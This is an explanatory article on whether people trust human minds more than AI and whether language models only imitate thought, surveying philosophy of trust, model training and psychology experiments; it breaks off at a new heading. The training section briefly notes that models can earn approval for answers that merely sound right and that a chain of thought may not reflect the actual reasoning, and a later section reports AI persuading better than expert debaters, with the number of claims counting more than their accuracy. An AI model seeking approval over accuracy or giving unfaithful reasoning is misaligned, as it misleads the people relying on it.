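# Trust in human and artificial minds: does it rest on thinking alike, and does current AI only imitate human thought?

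## What do trust, shared cognitive structure and imitation mean?

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people are willing to depend on a machine's judgement, why, and whether they are right to. A common opinion is that a human mind deserves more trust than an artificial one, because other humans think as we do and AI only imitates thinking. Today this opinion is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these networks to predict text and then usually train them further to answer, reason and act.

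Suppose a man has felt tired for months, has put on weight and feels cold in warm rooms. His doctor tells him he probably has an underactive thyroid and orders a blood test. He then types the same symptoms into a chatbot, which names the same illness and suggests the same test. He believes the doctor more. His reason is that the doctor thinks the way he does, while the chatbot only repeats what doctors write.

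He makes two claims. The first is that thinking alike is a reason to believe the doctor. The second is that the chatbot produces the words of a diagnosis without diagnosing anything. Either claim could be true while the other is false. A chatbot that only imitates might still name the right illness more often than the doctor, and then the man's preference would make him more likely to get a wrong diagnosis. A chatbot that does reason might do it in a way so foreign to him that he could not guess when it was about to make a mistake. And a doctor who thinks as he does may share his blind spots.

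### Trust and reliance

Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects the other to act in a particular way. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to 1990s research on organisations. Someone who trusts expects the other to act both competently and morally. Relying on something, such as a lift or a bridge, only means depending on it to perform, without assuming anything about its motives.

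In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by defining it as reliance on another's goodwill. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, and the customers have nowhere else to shop. They can still rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions, since poisoned customers are bad for profits, but they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. The difference shows when things go wrong, because people can be let down only by someone they trusted. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never depended on his goodwill.

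Baier also pointed out that trust nearly always involves entrusting someone with something one cares about and giving them some discretion in looking after it. The discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly. This part of her analysis fits the chatbot too. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as systems that can pursue questions on their own and that shape what people come to know. A chatbot that decides which illnesses to mention has discretion over something the man cares a good deal about.

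In the standard account in psychology, which Everett and colleagues adopt, the doctor's trustworthiness has three components. Ability is her skill at the task, such as telling thyroid disease from depression or anaemia. Benevolence is her concern for the patient's good. Integrity is her adherence to principles he would accept, such as telling him about an embarrassing error in his notes, or not letting a holiday paid for by a company influence which drug she prescribes. Research on machines often groups these components into performance trust, which concerns reliability and ability, and moral trust, which concerns whether the system is ethical and sincere. Everett and colleagues think sincerity has become more important now that chatbots have a reputation for stating falsehoods. A system may be very capable and also deceptive, so it can merit one kind of trust without the other.

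Trustworthiness is a property of the doctor or chatbot, whereas trust is the patient's attitude towards them. Perceived trustworthiness is the patient's estimate of how trustworthy they are, which he may base on thin evidence such as a confident manner. Trusting behaviour is what the patient then does, such as taking the pills. The review distinguishes these four because each can change without the others. In one cross-cultural preprint it describes, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either.

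Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy its object actually is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* calls trust "well-grounded" when the trusted person is trustworthy, and "justified" when the trust is rational, for instance because it is based on good evidence. If a patient has excellent evidence for trusting a doctor who turns out to be a fraud, the patient's trust is justified but not well-grounded.

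### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers think the man's comparison is mistaken from the start, because a chatbot is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. Ryan (2020) argues this in *In AI We Trust*. He lists five marks of trust: the truster is confident that the other will do something, believes the other competent to do it, is vulnerable if the other fails, may feel betrayed if that happens, and has a view about the other's motive. Ryan grants that AI can satisfy the first three, but argues that it fails the last two on both accounts in which motives matter. The affective account requires the trusted party to be moved by goodwill, and AI feels nothing towards anyone. The normative account requires the trusted party to be able to answer for a breach, and AI cannot bear responsibility. AI does satisfy a third, "rational" account, on which trust is just a prediction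 that the other will perform, but Ryan denies that this is trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would be unwise to call it trust.

Ryan also worries that if people call the machine trustworthy, its makers may escape blame for what it does. He has no objection to people trusting the company or the engineers and relying on the product. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, which summarises a model from management research, suggests that users will not always keep to this division. As a system seems more able to think and choose for itself, they place more of their trust in the system and less in its designer.

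Ryan limited his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and he treated any show of emotion by a machine as a response that someone had programmed in advance. That description doesn't fit language models, because nobody writes their replies in advance. The core of his argument still applies, since a system can produce unscripted sentences without caring about anything.

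The premise about goodwill has a more serious problem. People trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well, as the Stanford entry notes, and a confidence trickster depends on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones, on whose 1996 account Ryan draws, later gave up her own goodwill theory because she came to think that "goodwill" is too narrow if it covers only friendly feeling and almost meaningless if it covers every decent motive. Even in 1996 her exclusion of machines was less complete than Ryan's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as saying that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her examples of non-human things with wills were firms and government bodies, but her test required only a will, not a biological body.

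The same entry describes Katherine Hawley's view, in which trust depends on commitments rather than motives. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on her. Once she has in effect committed to feeding you, you trust her, and you may fairly expect an apology if she forgets. On this view, whether we can trust a chatbot depends on whether it can make commitments, not on whether it has feelings.

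Everett and colleagues reply differently to the philosophers. They argue that even if trust in AI is, strictly speaking, a conceptual mistake, people may still make it, and psychologists would still need to study it. The review cites a preprint, with which it shares two authors, in which participants found it sensible to talk of trusting an AI but not of trusting the moon or a number. This is evidence about how people speak and think, but it does not refute Ryan, who argues against an earlier proposal of the same kind that such trust is real but misplaced.

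The dispute leaves a usable distinction between reliance and trust. A patient relies on the chatbot when he counts on it to be accurate without assuming anything about why it answers as it does. He trusts it when he also expects it to act well, for example not to steer him towards a product or use flattery to talk him out of seeing a doctor. He can expect this, and be right or wrong, before anyone has settled whether the chatbot feels anything. The dispute also shows that "thinks as I do" is ambiguous. A man who says this of his doctor might mean that she draws conclusions the way he does or that she wants what he wants, and the goodwill theorists care only about the second.

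### Likeness at three levels

What does it mean for two minds to be alike? The neuroscientist David Marr held in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of any information-processing system needs three levels of description. The first states what the system computes and why. The second states how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The third states what physical material the procedure runs in. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, because that is the right way to combine prices into a bill. It might store the prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying as it goes, and it might do this with gears or transistors.

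Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. An old mechanical cash register and a child with a pencil may both add column by column and carry, though the register uses cogs and the child uses neurons. A pocket calculator gets the same total using binary circuits, so it matches them in what it computes but in little else. Two sisters have brains made of the same material, yet one adds 99 to 47 in columns while the other adds 100 to 47 and takes away 1.

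In the thyroid case, the doctor and the chatbot agree at Marr's first level, at least for this patient, because each goes from these symptoms to this illness. They differ at the third level, since the doctor's brain is made of cells and the chatbot runs on computer chips. Whether they agree at the second level is unclear. The doctor may have reasoned from the mechanism: thyroid hormone sets the pace of the body's metabolism, and too little of it leaves a person cold and slow. Or she may have recognised a pattern of symptoms she has seen in dozens of patients. The chatbot may have done something like either of these, or something with no human counterpart. We can't tell which from the fact that it runs on silicon or that it gave the same answer.

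Shared cognitive structure means similarity between two minds in the concepts, learning processes, drives and methods of inference that produce their behaviour. Concepts and methods of inference belong to Marr's second level. Drives belong partly to the first, which includes the computation's purpose. Learning needs a separate description, because Marr's levels describe a system as it is and leave out how it became that way. The claim that language models only imitate human thought is based on how they learned.

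### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers in three main steps.

The first is text prediction. The developer collects an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and has the network predict each word from the words before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. For example, if the network gave "cold" a probability of 0.2 in the sentence "An underactive thyroid makes people feel cold," the penalty is about 1.6. If it gave 0.8, the penalty is about 0.2. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This step is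 plainly imitation, because the target is always what somebody wrote. Developers usually follow it with a shorter round of the same training on example conversations, some written by people and some by other models, so that the network learns to answer questions instead of just continuing them.

The second step trains the model on human preferences. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains another network to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. This step trains the model to earn approval rather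 than to reproduce human text, though an answer that merely sounds right can also earn approval.

The third step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The attempts typically include a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In the simplest version of this training, the checker marks only the result. The model gets no extra reward for reasoning that reads like a person's, and nothing guarantees that the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The attempts look human at first because the model has already learned to predict human text, and reward can reinforce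 only what the model already sometimes does.

### Two senses of imitation

"AI only imitates" can mean two things. The first is imitation by origin, which means that the system was trained to reproduce human output, whatever it learned from that training. Every language model that begins with text prediction is an imitator in this sense, and nobody disputes this. The second is surface imitation, which means that the system produces human-looking output from regularities in wording, without making the inference that the output appears to express. The man with the thyroid complaint has surface imitation in mind, but his only evidence is that the chatbot learned from what doctors write, which shows only imitation by origin.

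An example from arithmetic shows why the evidence falls short. Suppose a network's training text contains the answers to a few thousand of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers. The network could lower its penalty by memorising those answers or by learning to carry digits. Either way, it would give the same answers to the sums in the text. But if 347 + 586 was not in the text, only a network that had learned to carry would have any means of reaching 933. Both kinds of network are imitators by origin, but only the one that memorised is a surface imitator. They differ in generalisation, which is how behaviour learned on some cases carries over to cases not met in training. Looking inside the networks to see what they compute would be another way to tell them apart. People have long disputed whether either kind of evidence could ever show that a machine thinks, and the best-known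 positions are those of Alan Turing and John Searle.

People can also be accused of only imitating thought. A medical student who has memorised that tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold suggest a thyroid problem, but can't say what the thyroid does, is imitating her teachers on the surface. She may later come to understand what she used to recite. A student or a language model might also infer in one subject and recite in another.

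### Reasoning and resemblance

Surface imitation means producing reasonable-looking words without reasoning. As a rough working definition, a system reasons when it reaches a conclusion by combining pieces of information in a way that bears on whether the conclusion is true, so that different information would have led to a different conclusion. This definition does not mention humans, so a system could meet it without reasoning as humans do. Whether a system reasons and whether it resembles human thought are therefore separate questions, and their answers can combine in four ways.

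| | Resembles human thought | Does not resemble human thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons** | A doctor who works from the symptoms to a cause by way of what thyroid hormone does | A chess program that compares millions of positions a second |
| **Does not reason** | A pupil who recites "seven eights are fifty-six" | A stored list that pairs each question with an answer |

The man's remark leaves out cases like the chess program. No person plays by searching through millions of positions, yet the program chooses its move based on what would follow from it, and would have chosen differently in a different position. A language model could likewise reason about thyroids in a way that no person does. Much ordinary human thought is recall and habit, like the pupil's, so a model that copied it faithfully would resemble people without reasoning.

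The two questions also need different evidence. If a chatbot makes the same mistakes as people and has trouble with the same problems, that is some evidence that it resembles them, but it tells us little about whether it reasons. Solving a problem unlike anything in its training would be some evidence of reasoning, though the method might still be one that no doctor would recognise.

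## Do people trust human minds more than AI?

Across hundreds of psychology experiments, people on average favour humans over AI, but the preference is small and reverses for some tasks. In several recent experiments, people who said they trusted AI less still let it change their minds.

### Aversion and appreciation

Two papers from before ChatGPT shaped this debate with opposite findings. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they would have done better to keep using it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarises this as people being less forgiving of an algorithm's errors than of a person's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg and colleagues found that people favoured advice from an algorithm over advice from other people.

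These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because people can prefer an algorithm at first and then abandon it. Everett and colleagues report that trust in AI falls quickly when people see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. A driver might prefer her satnav's directions to her passenger's, then stop using it for good after it sends her down a closed road, even though the passenger has been wrong more often.

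Strictly speaking, algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's when the algorithm performs at least as well. Many researchers now use "aversion" for any preference for the human, even a justified one, such as a patient's preference for a good doctor over a bad chatbot. Most of the figures below measure aversion in this looser sense.

### A human judge and an algorithmic judge

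Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked 608 Americans to imagine that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Some participants read that an experienced judge from the local court would decide the case. Others read that a fully automated AI system would decide it, using the legislation and past rulings. Each participant also read one of three versions of the divorce. In the simple version, the couple shared costs and property equally. The technically complex version added unequal shares, a mortgage and an inheritance, while the emotionally complex version added details such as the partner's mental health problems.

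Participants then rated their judge from 1 to 9 on fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into a trust score. The human judge scored 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71. Both scores were above the scale's midpoint of 5, so the typical participant trusted the algorithm somewhat, but less than the human.

This score measures perceived trustworthiness. Participants also rated how likely they would be to submit their case to the court, which is closer to a measure of trust itself. On a scale from 1 to 11, their answers averaged 8.39 with a human judge and 5.61 with the algorithm, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

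They also trusted the algorithm less in the emotionally complex divorce than in the simple one, while technical complications made no detectable difference to their trust in it. They rated the two complex divorces as equally complicated, so difficulty alone can't explain this. A second experiment, with 1,214 people, only partly supports the idea that people trust machines with rules and humans with feelings. The overall gap in trust was almost the same (6.58 against 5.65), and emotional details again lowered trust in the algorithm, but they lowered trust in the human judge too. The clearest difference between the judges was that the technical details, a mortgage and an inheritance, lowered trust in the human but not in the algorithm. All these effects of complexity were small compared with the overall gap between human and machine.

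The wording may have favored the human judge, since the researchers described the judge as "experienced" and the algorithm as a new system, though one that had been in place for some time. The divorces were also hypothetical. Still, the result is not limited to family courts. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, found that people thought a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did.

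### How large is the preference?

Experiments use different scales, so researchers compare their results by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is called Cohen's *d*. In the first judge experiment, the gap in trust was 0.93 points and the standard deviation was about 1.75, so *d* was about 0.53.

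Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 such effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was *d* = −0.21, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI. On the judge study's nine-point scale, that would be a gap of just over a third of a point.

Suppose we pick two people at random, one who rated a human and one who rated an AI. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that the human got the higher rating is Φ(|*d*|/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With no preference, the chance would be 50%. It is about 56% for a *d* of 0.21 and about 65% for the trust scores in the judge experiment. So a preference of the average size would be hard to notice in any two people but would show up clearly across thousands.

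Responses also varied widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion shrank over the years, particularly in judgements of AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. People may have grown used to AI or noticed that it had improved. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic experiments, and Zehnle and colleagues conclude that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it. If they are right, asking people to imagine bringing a divorce before a machine is likely to exaggerate their preference for humans.

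### Which tasks people would give to AI

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. They pooled 163 studies containing over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision, from cancer diagnosis to film recommendations. Coders rated each kind of decision on how capable AI seems at it compared with humans and how much it seems to call for personal treatment (MIT Sloan, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*).

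One version of the analysis splits the decisions at the median rating on each scale, so "more capable" means more capable than in the typical decision studied. The numbers below are average values of *d* from that version. A positive number means people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | +0.20 | −0.36 |
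| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed capable and the task seemed impersonal. MIT Sloan's examples are forecasting a product's sales and working out when an artist made a painting. AI has proved at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients are reluctant to rely on it because they want someone to treat their case individually. The man's thyroid complaint is probably a similar case. If so, better evidence of the chatbot's accuracy might not change his mind.

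Qin and colleagues found the same pattern after removing eight outliers, and again when they kept only the better-designed studies. But the pattern describes averages, and single studies vary a lot. For impersonal tasks at which AI seems capable, the researchers expect 80% of new studies to give a *d* between −0.26 and +0.66, so a fair number of them would still find a preference for humans.

They also tested whether people object to AI in emotional matters. Thirteen coders rated how emotional and how analytical each decision was, but no combination that included either rating predicted when people would prefer AI, which is another reason not to make too much of the emotionally complex divorce. The ratings came from coders rather than the people in the experiments, so they are better evidence of which tasks people want humans to do than of what those people were thinking.

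The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to AI with a body, whereas Qin and colleagues, as MIT reports, found people more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms. For chatbots, which have no bodies, this disagreement matters less than the age of the evidence. The newest articles Qin and colleagues pooled date from 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, so the near-zero aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found in recent years is probably a better guide to how people regard chatbots now.

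### Differences between countries

How much people prefer a human may depend on which humans are available. Yalcin and colleagues recruited only Americans, and warn that people in countries where few trust the courts might trust an algorithmic judge more. The economy may also matter. Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to AI in countries with lower unemployment, and one of them, Jackson Lu, suggested to MIT that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it.

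Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries, using data from 2024, on how people's experiences with AI relate to their trust in it and in the companies behind it. Such surveys can show who trusts AI and where. But to find out whether people trust humans more, researchers have to ask about trust in both, because respondents who give AI a low score might give a stranger or a judge a low score too.

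*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) compared how much 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human and AI advisers on moral questions. People generally trusted the human advisers more. The difference was greatest for utilitarian advice, which judges an act by its overall consequences (as in sacrificing one person to save five), and smaller for deontological advice, which appeals to duties or rules. Yet participants tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe found the same mismatch between stated trust and behaviour.

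### What people say and what they do

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, examined this mismatch by keeping the advice the same and changing only its supposed source. They gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice arguing for either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

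Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. But labelling the advice as the philosopher's or the AI's made no detectable difference to their decisions. Under both labels, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice.

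The study had too few participants to prove that the label had no effect. Its published statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between the two sources, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar influence in two studies, one of them with twenty dilemmas, so the evidence does not come from one small sample alone.

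In a second experiment, Landes and colleagues had 490 people ask an AI for advice before it advised them on a dilemma. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to be useless to some participants. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance to someone who complained that teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated the useless version far lower than the useful one. But when both groups then received the same prewritten advice on the dilemma, presented as coming from the AI they had used, it changed their answers by about the same amount.

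This seems inconsistent with the 2015 finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. A third experiment may explain why. Giving good reasons for a recommendation made it no more persuasive than giving none, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Participants appear to have checked each answer for obvious nonsense instead of keeping track of past errors. Someone who uses a chatbot this way may sincerely say he doesn't trust it and then accept its next plausible answer.

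AI can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed nearly 19,000 typed conversations, in most of which an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind. The humans included world-champion debaters, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. The debaters moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants who could give away any part of a £1 bonus gave about 15 pence more, on average, after talking to the AI.

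The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results don't show that people trust AI. The experiments did find that people can be persuaded without a human's words, and they give some evidence that seeming human isn't what persuades people. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, people rated it as more human-like, but it became less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

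The AI might have been just as persuasive if people had known what it was. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which fits what Landes and colleagues found for moral advice. But a change of mind is weak evidence of trust, because people can accept a good argument from someone they distrust. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often treat such changes as persuasion rather than trusting behaviour.

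Handing a decision over to an AI is a better test of trust, because the person bears the risk if the AI gets it wrong. The judge experiments came closer to this by measuring people's willingness to submit their case. The preference for humans was larger on this measure, with a *d* of about 1.0, roughly twice the gap in trust scores. These were only stated intentions, but Everett and colleagues also describe people who say they trust an AI system and then don't use it, perhaps because the risk seems too high. Similarly, the man with the thyroid complaint might believe the chatbot that he needs a blood test but still want his doctor to decide on the treatment.

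## Do people trust humans because humans seem to think as they do?

A feeling of similarity probably explains part of people's greater trust in humans. The most direct evidence comes from one online experiment with 300 people, which concerned similarity in general rather than similarity of thinking. Other explanations are at least as well supported.

### What would show that similarity causes trust

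The man with the thyroid complaint may believe that he trusts his doctor because she thinks as he does, and be wrong about his own motives. The doctor differs from the chatbot in many other ways. She has a face, she seems to care about him, and he can complain to the clinic if she gets it wrong. We can't tell which of these differences matters by comparing his trust in the two.

To find out, researchers would have to change how similar a decision-maker seems, keep everything else the same, and see whether trust changes. If similarity causes trust, people should trust a doctor less when she is made to seem less like them, and trust a chatbot more when it is made to seem more like them. The researchers would also have to decide at random who sees which version, because people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to see them as similar to themselves. And the similarity would have to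 be in how the two seem to think. A patient may trust his doctor more because they support the same football team, but that wouldn't show that he trusts her because she seems to think as he does.

### The illusion of understanding

In 2013 an American, Eric Loomis, pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence. Its length depended partly on an algorithm that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so he couldn't find out how it had calculated his risk. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out in *The Human Black-Box* that judges rarely explain how they estimate this risk either, but this seems to worry people less. In three preliminary experiments with about 600 people, the researchers found that participants wanted more explanation from an algorithm than from a judge, a recruiter or a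 radiologist doing the same job.

Bonezzi and colleagues proposed that people only think they understand human decisions. People often overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A cyclist, for example, may discover it when he tries to draw how his gears work. Bonezzi and colleagues thought the illusion would be stronger for human decisions than for those of algorithms because of projection, which means using one's own thoughts and feelings as a guide to another's. Someone who wonders how a judge decides on parole may imagine how he would decide it himself and mistake the result for knowledge of the judge. He is less likely to do this with an algorithm because it seems less like him.

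To test for the illusion, they had about 1,200 people rate how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm made a decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some participants gave their rating straight away. Others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know a step.

| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
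|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Whether a job applicant's video interview is good enough | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows joint disease | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered people's confidence about both the human and the algorithm, but more so for the human. In the parole experiment, the gap between judge and algorithm fell from 1.39 points to 0.19. A gap of 0.80 remained for recruiters, perhaps because many people have had a job interview and know something about how recruiters choose.

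A further experiment, with 400 people, tested whether projection was responsible. The researchers told some participants that ordinary people are pretty good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. Those told that people are good at it felt they better understood how they would make the judgement themselves. They also felt they better understood how a judge makes it (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups hardly differed in how well they felt they understood the algorithm (3.96 against 3.99).

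People's understanding of their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their understanding of the judge (*r* = .760) than with their understanding of the algorithm (*r* = .478), where 1 would be a perfect match. We would expect this if people use themselves as a model of the judge. The second correlation is still sizeable, so participants may have projected onto the algorithm too, or some may just have chosen high numbers throughout.

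Bonezzi and colleagues then changed how similar the human seemed by asking some participants to write about the fundamental ways they differed from a radiologist. These participants rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25 on average, compared with 4.17 among people who hadn't done the exercise. The illusion, measured as how far a person's rating fell after trying to explain, shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. Writing about one's differences from an algorithm had no detectable effect.

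But the exercise may have worked for another reason. Anyone who lists her differences from a radiologist will probably think of the radiologist's medical training. Remembering how little she knows about scans could lower her confidence even if she had never projected her own thinking onto the radiologist.

### The experiment that measured trust

All these results concern how well people think they understand a decision. Only one experiment in the series measured trust, and it appears in the supplement to *The Human Black-Box*. Its 300 participants read about companies that screen job applicants by recorded video. One group read that a recruiter reviews the videos. A second group read the same thing after writing about how they differed from a recruiter. The third group read that an algorithm reviews them. Everyone rated their understanding of the process, then imagined they had applied for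 a job and failed the screening, and rated how much they would trust the decision. A separate sample of 150 people rated how similar they felt to the decision-maker. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Decision-maker | Similarity | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 4.86 | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after writing about differences | 3.68 | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 2.99 | 4.09 | 2.88 |

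This tests causation in one of the two directions. The recruiter's job and decision stayed the same, and trust fell by 0.42 points when the recruiter seemed less similar. That is about 36% of the 1.17-point gap in trust between the recruiter and the algorithm. The true share could be higher, because the exercise closed only about 63% of the gap in similarity between them. If trust falls in proportion to similarity, closing the whole gap would remove a little over half of the recruiter's advantage in trust.

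But these estimates are very imprecise. Based on the published statistics, the true fall in trust could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.83 points, so similarity might account for almost none of the human's advantage or for most of it.

The researchers also estimated how much of the advantage came from people feeling that they understood the decision. Participants rated their understanding of the algorithm 1.52 points lower than their understanding of the recruiter, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.29 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.44 points, or a little over a third of the gap. The other 0.74 points must come from something else. The 0.44 points may not be a causal effect either, because trusting a decision might make people feel that they understand it.

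The experiment also tested something broader than the man's claim about his doctor. Participants could write about any difference they thought fundamental, such as a recruiter's power over applicants. They rated whether they shared characteristics with the decision-maker, not whether the two thought alike. The researchers never tried to make the algorithm seem more similar.

Projection can also make people trust humans less. Bonezzi and colleagues give the example of someone inclined to favour people of his own sex or ethnic background. He may assume that a recruiter has the same inclination and therefore prefer an algorithm. Even if projection raises trust on average, it may be a poor guide to who deserves trust.

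### Explaining how a medical AI works

If people trust humans partly because they feel they understand them, explaining an AI system should make people more willing to use it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, with experiments on skin cancer detection. They first found the same illusion as Bonezzi and colleagues. In early results from the project, presented in a poster (Cadario, 2020), having to explain how a doctor examines skin scans lowered people's felt understanding from 5.08 to 4.52. For an algorithm, the ratings were 3.99 before explaining and 3.83 after.

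The researchers then showed some people a diagram of how the doctor or algorithm reaches a diagnosis. In one experiment, people without the diagram were more willing to use a doctor than an algorithm (5.18 against 4.61 out of 7). Among people who saw it, the difference disappeared (5.32 against 5.31). In another experiment, a diagram roughly halved the gap, from 1.08 points to 0.58.

These results fit the idea that feeling you understand a provider matters, but they don't show whether that feeling or the provider's similarity to a human made the difference. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes one of the diagrams, which used the same four features of a mole (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter) for both the doctor and the algorithm. Participants learned how the algorithm works, but they may also have concluded that it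 works much as a doctor does. Also, the outcome was willingness to use a service, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

Cadario and colleagues also ran Google ads for a skin cancer app. People clicked on 6.36% of the ads that briefly described what the algorithm compares, and on 3.29% of those that didn't. Clicks are real behaviour, but they may reflect only curiosity.

Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, asked 200 patients at a large hospital in western China whether they wanted pharmacists or robots to prepare their intravenous medicines. The researchers told the patients that pharmacists and robots performed about equally well, but 187 chose the pharmacists. The patients also trusted the pharmacists more (5.07 out of 7, against 3.95 for the robots).

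In a later experiment with 130 people, participants again trusted pharmacists more than robots and felt that they understood them better. But on a three-question test of how the medicines are prepared, they averaged 1.14 correct answers about pharmacists and 0.95 about robots. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would average one. In Gong and colleagues' statistical model, felt understanding accounted for about 60% of the gap in trust, a larger share than in the recruiter experiment. In another experiment, a consent form that explained the process raised people's felt understanding of the robot from 3.72 to 5.19. Apparently, people can come to feel that they understand a machine by reading an explanation, without coming to see it as a mind like their own.

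Feeling well informed about AI in general does not reliably make people trust it. Health Exec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI* describes research by Chen and Cui, who suggest that misconceptions about AI put off some people who say they know a lot about it. People who used AI often were less averse.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which a language model explained an AI's diagnoses to people without medical training. The explanations improved people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

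### Making an AI seem more human

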